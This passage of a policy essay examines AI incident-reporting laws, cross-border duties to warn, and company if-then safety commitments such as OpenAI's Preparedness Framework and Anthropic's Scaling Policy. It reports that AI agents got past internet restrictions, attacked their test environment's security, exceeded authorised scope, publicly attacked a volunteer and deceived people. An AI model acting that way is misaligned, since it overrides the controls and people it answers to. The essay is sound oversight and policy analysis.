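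The first report also requires little information. In Illinois it consists of the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. An engineer could write it in half an hour, although legal review would probably take longer. The New York law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which should reassure companies worried about liability.

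Staged reporting answers the objection about missing details well, but it works less well when the company doesn't know whether the event qualifies. The Illinois deadline begins only when the company has reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, and by then the hours when a report would be most useful may have passed. A separate notice for suspected incidents, with no penalty for being wrong, would help more, but it would also produce more false alarms for the agency to sort through.

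### Where does the report go next?

In the United States, AI developers report incidents to state governments, while the incident channel with China will run between national governments. No federal law yet requires developers to report such incidents. Latham & Watkins mention a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

California's emergency office and attorney general "may" send a report to the federal government, and Illinois uses the same word, so neither state has to. For a report to get from an American company to a Chinese hospital, one more official would have to pass it on, and that official could decide not to.

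Neither state's list of permitted recipients names foreign governments. New York's is broader, since its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" and may consider the need to coordinate. A foreign ministry is arguably a governmental entity, but an office inside a state financial regulator is unlikely to rely on that reading to send reports abroad. The 24-hour rule may also allow disclosure to a foreign authority. It requires disclosure to an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction", which could be the Japanese police if the people in danger are in Osaka. The legislators were probably thinking of their own police, but the wording does not prevent a company from contacting police in another country.

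All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but does not prevent officials from sharing them with other governments. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on, and a cautious official could use any of these as a reason to wait. The states will also publish anonymous yearly summaries, with California's beginning in January 2027. These could help other countries spot trends, but they may appear months after an incident, too late to help stop an agent that is still deleting files.

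The EU has firmer rules for sharing reports internally. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident under Article 73. The Omnibus created a different route for some high-risk systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of these systems will report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and the incident happens in Portugal, the new paragraph requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority. It doesn't mention the Portuguese authority, although a general duty to cooperate might require the Office to inform it too.

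Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Officials would need to negotiate that agreement before an emergency. Under China's measures, operators report incidents to regulators, who pass the most serious ones on to national authorities. The measures set out no route for reporting to other countries. National reporting laws largely leave diplomats to decide whether a state should have to warn its neighbours.

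### A common form

The common reporting framework that the OECD published in February 2025 could serve as a shared form. It lists 29 items of information about an AI incident, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and which AI system was involved. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadlines.

It has had some influence on the EU. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align EU reporting with it, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But the draft leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most likely to cause an emergency.

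A common form would mainly shorten checking (*e*), because officials wouldn't have to ask each other what an entry meant. The American forms collect much less information. California's covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A company can fill it in quickly and it contains little that could leak, but it leaves out the times and addresses that a hospital's technicians need.

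The form can't determine which events should be reported. If an AI system ruins a company's records without injuring anyone, that is an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes damage to property. It may be a serious incident in the EU, but in California it is normally not reportable unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. The framework also comes from the OECD, which China doesn't belong to, so Chinese officials may want to renegotiate its categories before using them on the incident channel.

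## When should one state have to warn another?

No treaty in force obliges one state to warn another about an AI incident as such. States have such duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and people who want a similar duty for AI usually model it on those. Neither model fits well, because outsiders often can't detect an AI incident and it may have no obvious home country. A 2026 study led by the non-profit Arcadia Impact is the most detailed attempt to work out which AI incidents other governments need to hear about.

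### Sixty-eight hours of silence

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats began asking Moscow questions. Soviet television announced the accident at 9:02 that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

States adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. States must give warning when an accident could release radioactive material across a border in a way that matters for another state's safety. The treaty covers any reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste, transport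 and radioactive power sources in spacecraft, according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The duty to warn other states of a nuclear accident doesn't depend on how bad the accident is at home. The Arcadia Impact study by Gomez and colleagues points out that the seven-level scale for rating nuclear accidents came four years after that duty and serves to inform the public. An official can therefore send the warning before anyone has agreed on a rating.

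BNRA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires the state involved to "forthwith notify" the countries that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. "Forthwith" means at once, but the treaty sets no limit in hours. Without a fixed deadline, officials can't wait until the last permitted hour, but it is also harder to prove that a government was late.

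The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Europeans learned of the release from detectors rather than through the convention.

### Three days for an outbreak

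The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set two deadlines that total about three days. National authorities must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, according to an amended text published by the Council of the EU.

Officials decide with a flowchart, which the regulations call a decision instrument. Four diseases always require a notice, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new type of human influenza, and SARS. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

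- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yeses mean that they must notify. They don't need to know what caused the outbreak.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of how this works. On 27 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan reported a cluster of strange pneumonia cases. The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December. By then, the answers to the first two questions were clearly yes. On 31 December the commission published a statement, which WHO staff found online. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January.

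| If the 72 hours began with | The notice was due by |
|---|---|
| The doctor's report, 27 December | 30 December |
| The city's urgent notices, 30 December | 2 January |
| The public statement, 31 December | 3 January |

China was four days late, one day late or on time, depending on the row. The last two rows are fairer, because the deadlines apply to national authorities, not to a local doctor. China did worse on a separate rule that gives a state 24 hours to answer, or at least acknowledge, a question from WHO. The most damaging delay probably came afterwards. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by about 3 January, but other countries couldn't see it until a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January. A deadline for the first message does little to speed up the release of details that other countries need.

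### Why AI fits neither model

Both systems work partly because governments can find things out for themselves. Sweden had radiation detectors, and WHO had staff reading Chinese websites. AI has no equivalent of the detectors, and monitoring public sources for AI incidents is slow. Gomez and colleagues report that the OECD's automated monitor, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day, takes one to four days to handle an event and is skewed towards English-language outlets. Most entries in the public AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the incident.

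A government also has to know that the incident is its own to report. Over a third of recent incidents have no known AI developer, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it was unclear which state should have reported the incident.

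Some nuclear plants are privately owned too, but the government licenses them and knows where they all are. It has no comparable list of companies that run AI agents, and what it knows about the few developers it does follow depends on national reporting rules, which also have gaps.

Copying can also make it unclear which state should give the warning. A reactor has one location, and the health regulations make each state responsible for events in its own territory. A stolen model could run on rented servers in ten countries, and each government could reasonably think that one of the other nine should give the warning.

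Military secrecy also complicates a duty to warn. The nuclear convention lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A duty for AI would probably need a similar exception for military systems before the big military powers would accept it, although an error in one of those systems is among the incidents a neighbour would most want explained.

### Eight criteria for a warning

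Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for fields such as finance and health. They kept eight, which assessors work through in order:

1. Was AI a cause? If nobody is sure, the case stays open while they find out.
2. Is the system in scope? The study proposes no exclusions, but it respects those in existing law, such as the EU's for military AI.
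3. Has the AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Or can the developer not confirm that it is able to intervene or shut the system down? One yes is enough to escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors add up the harm. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar setting and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
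5. What harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Is the harm already in several countries, or spreading in a way that only action abroad can stop?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, and could the same failure happen elsewhere?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

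Intent is deliberately absent from the list because people can rarely establish it in the first hours. The health regulations also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This approach makes sense for AI because victims of a runaway agent and victims of a hacker need much the same technical facts.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents, all but one or two of which clearly involved AI. For each incident, they noted where it left the flowchart and which data were missing.

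| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, makes sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Combined harm in at least 12 countries |
| Researchers find an open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
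| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Combined harm, including deaths |
| An agent publicly attacks a software volunteer | Alert | Could become severe at scale |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |
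| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian-linked network plants false news for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity |

They also varied the facts to see when the result would change. If thieves had used the access tokens in Moltbook's database to move money, the alert would have become an escalation. If an AI model had demonstrably helped with the ricin, the case would have gone from discard to immediate escalation. The second change is a bit worrying because only the police and the AI company would hold the chat logs containing the evidence, so a foreign government would see the same plot whether or not the model had helped.

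The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes. The criteria failed most obviously in the targeting case, which Gomez and colleagues considered the most severe of the ten. They suggest at least recording such cases or referring them to someone else.

The results are less solid than the table suggests, because the study's main text and appendix give different reasons for escalating two of the cases. In the main text, the hacking case escalates immediately, but in the appendix it meets none of the three immediate conditions and escalates on severity. The Grok case escalates on severity in the main text, but in the appendix it reaches only level 3 and escalates because the harm had spread. Both cases escalate in either version, but the reason matters because an immediate condition lets officials send a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. The people who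 designed the criteria didn't settle on one reason for either case, and two rival governments will find it harder to agree.

### The hospital case, criterion by criterion

In the invented case, the billing agent gets into a foreign hospital group's servers and deletes patient files. Applying the questions from Gomez and colleagues, who did not assess this case, gives a clear answer at some points in the incident and a strange one at others.

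| Criterion | While the agent is deleting files | After an engineer shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes, though only the company can see it | Yes |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate condition? | Escalate, unless the developer has confirmed that it can cut the agent off | No |
| 4. Pattern? | Only if similar agents did similar things recently | Same |
| 5. Severity? | Level 3 or 4; level 4 means escalate | Same |
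| 6. Spread? | Still spreading across a border, and only the company abroad can stop it: escalate | All the harm is in one country and has stopped: continue |
| 7. Permanent damage? | Not reached | Some lost files, but no effects in other countries: continue |
| 8. Near miss? | Not reached | Alert if something severe nearly happened and could happen elsewhere; otherwise discard |

If assessors rate the harm at level 3, the case escalates at 2 a.m. and may be discarded at 3 a.m. But the hospitals need the message just as much at 3 a.m., because their technicians are still looking for an attacker.

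The study counts warning other countries as a purpose of the sixth criterion, but its flowchart skips the relevant questions once the harm has stopped spreading. A simple fix would be to ask whether people abroad still lack information they need to limit the damage. If they do, somebody should at least send an alert.

### How badly written triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found three common ways of missing incidents. A treaty that copied those laws would miss incidents in the same three ways.

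The most serious problem is waiting for confirmed harm. SB 53, for example, counts the theft of a model only once it has led to death or injury, which the developer is unlikely to see. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. The International Health Regulations already do this for smallpox, requiring states to report even a single case.

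The laws also judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a government that assessed them individually would never send a warning. The EU's rules for banks avoid this problem by requiring banks to add up related computer failures over six months. This is harder for AI because related incidents may involve several companies, and a central body would have to see reports from all of them. Even central reporting would not have exposed the Russian campaign, because three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts and journalists connected the incidents, sometimes years later, when the study's own windows of 30 to 90 days would already have closed.

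The remaining problem is thresholds that nobody can test in time. One trigger in the AI Act is an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which an engineer can't measure during an emergency. SB 53's figures for catastrophic deaths and damage are easy to test but exclude too many incidents. The bank rules are again a useful compromise because they use several modest figures, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two EU countries. A treaty could set similar thresholds, such as the number of hospitals that can't open their files.

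A shorter version of the study adds a fourth problem, harm that never stops. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such harm constantly crosses borders, so a simple cross-border trigger would always be on. Gomez and colleagues propose warning only when the rate rises abnormally, which is how banks treat fraud. This is a good idea for public health but has little to do with emergencies.

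### Has anyone proposed a duty between states?

Several partial attempts exist, but none is an AI version of the nuclear convention. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and doesn't list the incidents that parties must report, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

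A UN advisory body suggested in 2023 that a future institution might monitor AI risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. Its final report, a year later, did not recommend setting up an AI agency yet. Governments have since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which obliges a state to report anything. The network of national AI safety institutes, which started work in November 2024, has run joint tests of models, but its members have no duty to notify each other of incidents, and China isn't a member. The US–China incident channel is a political commitment, and neither government has published a rule on when it must send a message.

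Older law covers some AI emergencies because of their effects. The nuclear convention would apply if an AI system caused a reactor accident, and the health regulations would apply if it helped someone release a virus. But Gomez and colleagues note that governments would report the accident or outbreak without necessarily looking for the AI behind it, which might be in another country.

There may also be a general duty to warn. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. By analogy, a government that knew an AI agent on its territory was wrecking foreign hospitals might break the law by staying silent. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted a rule that a state must warn others of emergencies "without delay". However, the draft covers only harm through physical consequences, and states have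 not turned it into a treaty. Lawyers could disagree about whether a deleted file is a physical consequence, so a duty officer needs a clearer rule.

### When is a false alarm worth it?

The case against a duty to warn early is that governments would often be wrong, and would be penalized for warning even when they were right. South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The next government to find a dangerous variant may be less willing to report it as a result.

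A simple calculation shows why governments would warn too rarely if left to themselves. Suppose that an early warning about a real AI emergency saves the affected country $100 million, and that a false one costs it $2 million in needless shutdowns. Any warning costs the sender $5 million in embarrassment and lost business. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, a warning is worth sending for the two countries together when

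100*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 5 > 0, or *p* > 7%

But suppose the sender gets only a tenth of the benefit, in goodwill or in favours later. It gains from sending the warning only when

10*p* − 5 > 0, or *p* > 50%

When the chance is between 7% and 50%, the sender has a good reason to say nothing, but the two countries would be better off if it gave a warning. A duty to warn would help in this range because it would change the consequences of staying silent.

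The opposing worry is that recipients will start to ignore warnings. If every message had a 10% chance of being real, a duty officer would see, on average, nine false alarms for each emergency. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process, while waiting can let the harm spread. Sending doubtful cases as alerts between technicians, without involving ministers, would make false alarms much less disruptive.

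Governments can also make it less risky to send a warning. Aviation rules require accident investigators to look for ways to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this essential to getting people to report near misses. A treaty on AI could similarly keep first notices confidential and bar governments from treating them as an admission of fault. It couldn't stop a country from blocking a foreign AI service after a warning, just as the health regulations didn't stop the travel bans.

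The best starting point is probably a short list of events that always require a notice, as smallpox does, with optional alerts for everything else. The study's third criterion is a good draft of that list, though it would meet strong resistance. If a model were stolen from a country's leading developer, the government would have to tell its rivals, even though one of them might already have it. Governments might agree more readily to report a loss of control, since an agent that nobody can stop could spread to any country's servers.

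## Do if-then commitments hold when their conditions are met?

AI companies have tried to settle in advance part of how they will respond to warnings, by promising to add safeguards, or to stop, once their models become dangerous enough. These promises had their first serious test in 2026. OpenAI found that a model had reached the highest risk level in its policy, held back some of the work, added safeguards and released the model. The policy allowed all of these steps. Its rival Anthropic had already replaced its promise to pause with one that depends on what other companies do.

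### A dangerous capability, a test, safeguards and a pause

Under an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards that must be ready before it releases a model with that capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the non-profit METR develop the idea, describes this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could replace a human expert advising on chemical or biological weapons.

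A model has this capability if it gives a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise.

The ideal test would give such people a laboratory and the model, then see whether they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers could have volunteers work with a harmless germ that poses similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat program, to learn where novices most need help. In 2024, most companies used much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does worse on these than a person without AI is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well might still be useless to a novice whose cultures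 keep dying. As models improve, the easy tests therefore stop being reassuring long before they prove any danger. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the dangerous capability.

His example requires two safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse. The company can check the first safeguard by hiring people to try to break it. The second is harder to check, since a single weakness can defeat otherwise good security.

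If the company can't provide both, it must not release or even store the model. Taken literally, this would require the company to delete a model it had spent a great deal of money on. A sensible company would stop training at the first warning signs, while stopping is still fairly cheap.

### What companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists companies from the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki puts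 the total at 20.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them. Each also promised, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The text, which Karnofsky quotes, covers all four parts of an if-then commitment.

The main weakness is that every company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could build equally dangerous models, and only one of them would have to stop. (At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.)

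The 20 companies that signed commitments at Seoul were supposed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Even if all twelve were signatories, at least eight signatories did neither that year, though some may have relied on a framework from 2024.

Publishing a framework is also easier than deciding how to respond to each dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's first one listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but did not specify which safeguards went with which capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to the most dangerous capabilities, which the company had to do a year later.

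### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework calls its top two capability levels High and Critical. The company weakened the wording of its promise between the framework's first version, from December 2023, and the April 2025 version.

| Level | Rule in 2023 | Rule in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Release only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
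| Critical | Continue development only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development too |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group advises on which safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees their decisions.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

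On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for a model called Astra. The next day it announced the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with tighter security and a pause in any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. OpenAI acted on reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work.

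OpenAI published the evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

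Two days later the company began releasing the model. It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, trained the model to refuse more requests, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

The release was consistent with the 2025 policy, which doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards took Astra from critical to medium, a drop of two levels. OpenAI might have made the same decision, but the decision would have been harder to defend.

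How good were the safeguards? In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

The true figure could be much lower, because attempts resemble each other and OpenAI also uses separate software to spot abuse and watches risky accounts more closely. Still, the calculation shows that a refusal rate is weak evidence of how much risk remains. The framework doesn't help either, because it gives no number for "sufficiently minimize."

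The evidence on unauthorised actions is more encouraging. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so outside confirmation would be useful.

### Which pauses did the policy require?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, and its framework explains only some of this.

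| Action | Written condition | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses work on Astra that lacks the new security controls | Safeguards during development at Critical | Largely, although OpenAI acted before it was sure |
| Pauses some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | None that clearly applies | No, OpenAI decided this at the time |
| Holds back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Safeguards during development at Critical | Partly; OpenAI chose how much evidence to wait for |
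| Limits Astra's hacking abilities before release | Sufficient safeguards before release | Yes in some form, but OpenAI chose the limits |
| Pauses again in September and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly the same two conditions | Unclear |

An incident prompted the two-week pause, which applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models that OpenAI planned to release. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. Astra took no part in the break-in, so the models that attacked Hugging Face were below that level.

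The framework has a serious gap because its thresholds measure only what a model can do, while the damage also depends on what the model actually does and what its surroundings let it reach. A model rated High can do more harm in a badly guarded test environment than one rated Critical in a well-guarded one. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools.

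The same document describes a rule that fits emergencies better. Software monitors the model's activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

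This is also an if-then commitment, but it works in minutes and favours stopping in doubtful cases. It applies to OpenAI's own research, though Astra's customers get similar monitoring. If the billing company in the hospital case had built its agent on Astra, the software might have stopped the deletions while everyone at the company was asleep. However, it will sometimes stop legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes.

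OpenAI's September decisions are harder to classify. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The framework may have required both decisions, because safeguards that an agent can get past do little to minimise risk. But OpenAI's leaders could equally have acted because they thought going ahead would be reckless, whatever the framework required. The difference matters to anyone relying on the framework, because new leaders might judge the next case differently.

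### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. In the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which might not mean a pause.

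On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when it comes to the industry measures. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
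- All rivals with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are worse.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably when a pause would be most valuable and most expensive. Anthropic softened this slightly in April. By July, version 3.4 of the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which does not commit it to pausing.

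The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Anthropic responds that it had always called the policy a living document and changed it openly. It also says that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

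Both sides have a point. Anthropic did not secretly ignore a condition that a model had met. But an if-then commitment is much less useful if the company that made it can withdraw it when the condition is close to being met.

### Moving the threshold

A company can also leave a commitment in place but redefine the condition that triggers it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, and changed more than the wording about pauses.

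One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the February version, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of earlier progress into one. Under the July version, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly cause the overall rate of progress to double. Anthropic clarified that a constant rate wouldn't count, even if AI tools were the only thing preventing a slowdown. For example, if AI doubled research productivity but shortages of chips and money halved it again, progress would stay level and the model would not meet the second July condition.

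Anthropic has a fair reason for this. It wants to detect the start of runaway improvement rather than ordinary help from good software, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Karnofsky warned in 2024 that early commitments would need plenty of revision. Still, a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it will always have both good reasons and convenient ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework now that models are reaching the top thresholds. OpenAI says it wants to go beyond the current rules, so the revision may well make them stricter.

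*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher version of this criticism. If people in 2020 had written conditions for a pause, they would probably have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and nobody has paused. The essay therefore argues that companies should pause now, as if they had made the promise then. The exercise is a useful check on how quickly standards drift, but hindsight makes it too easy to choose conditions. Someone in 2020 might just as well have picked harmless ones, such as a model passing a bar exam.

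### Does it help if only one company stops?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic goes further in its policy, claiming that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research that depends on having advanced models.

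A simple example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful developer has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless rivals have a 10% chance each. These numbers are invented. If all three continue, the total risk is

1 − 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 22%

If the careful developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk is

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%

So the pause still helps, even though nobody else joins. It backfires only if the rivals become more dangerous as a result, perhaps because they have no careful competitor to copy or because they win its customers and grow faster. If each rival's risk rises to 13%, the total becomes

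1 − 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 24%

The main question is therefore how much a careful company's presence improves its rivals' behaviour. It could have a real effect; other developers have copied the idea of a safety framework, for example. But the effect is hard to measure, and a company whose income depends on continuing to compete is badly placed to judge it.

Karnofsky anticipated this problem and suggested an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitments if someone who doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. OpenAI has a milder version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. These clauses make commitments easier to sign, but they also let one careless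 company release all the others from theirs.

Anthropic's second condition works the other way round, since its duty becomes stricter when its rivals are careful. If every company adopted this rule, they could all end up careful, which makes it a better basis for cooperation. The trouble is that Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about all of its relevant rivals. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and each has an 80% chance of being able to prove it. The condition is met with a probability of only

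0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Outside evaluators could raise this number. Anthropic promises an external review when a risk report covers highly capable models and its public version is heavily redacted. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, receive a nearly complete report and publish their comments, ideally within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic freely but can't stop a release. This is a good start for a single company, but satisfying a condition about rivals would require reviews of similar quality at those companies too.

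Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from chasing large profits, and wanted regulation to back them up. California's SB 53 does part of this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers can still withdraw a promise by changing the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

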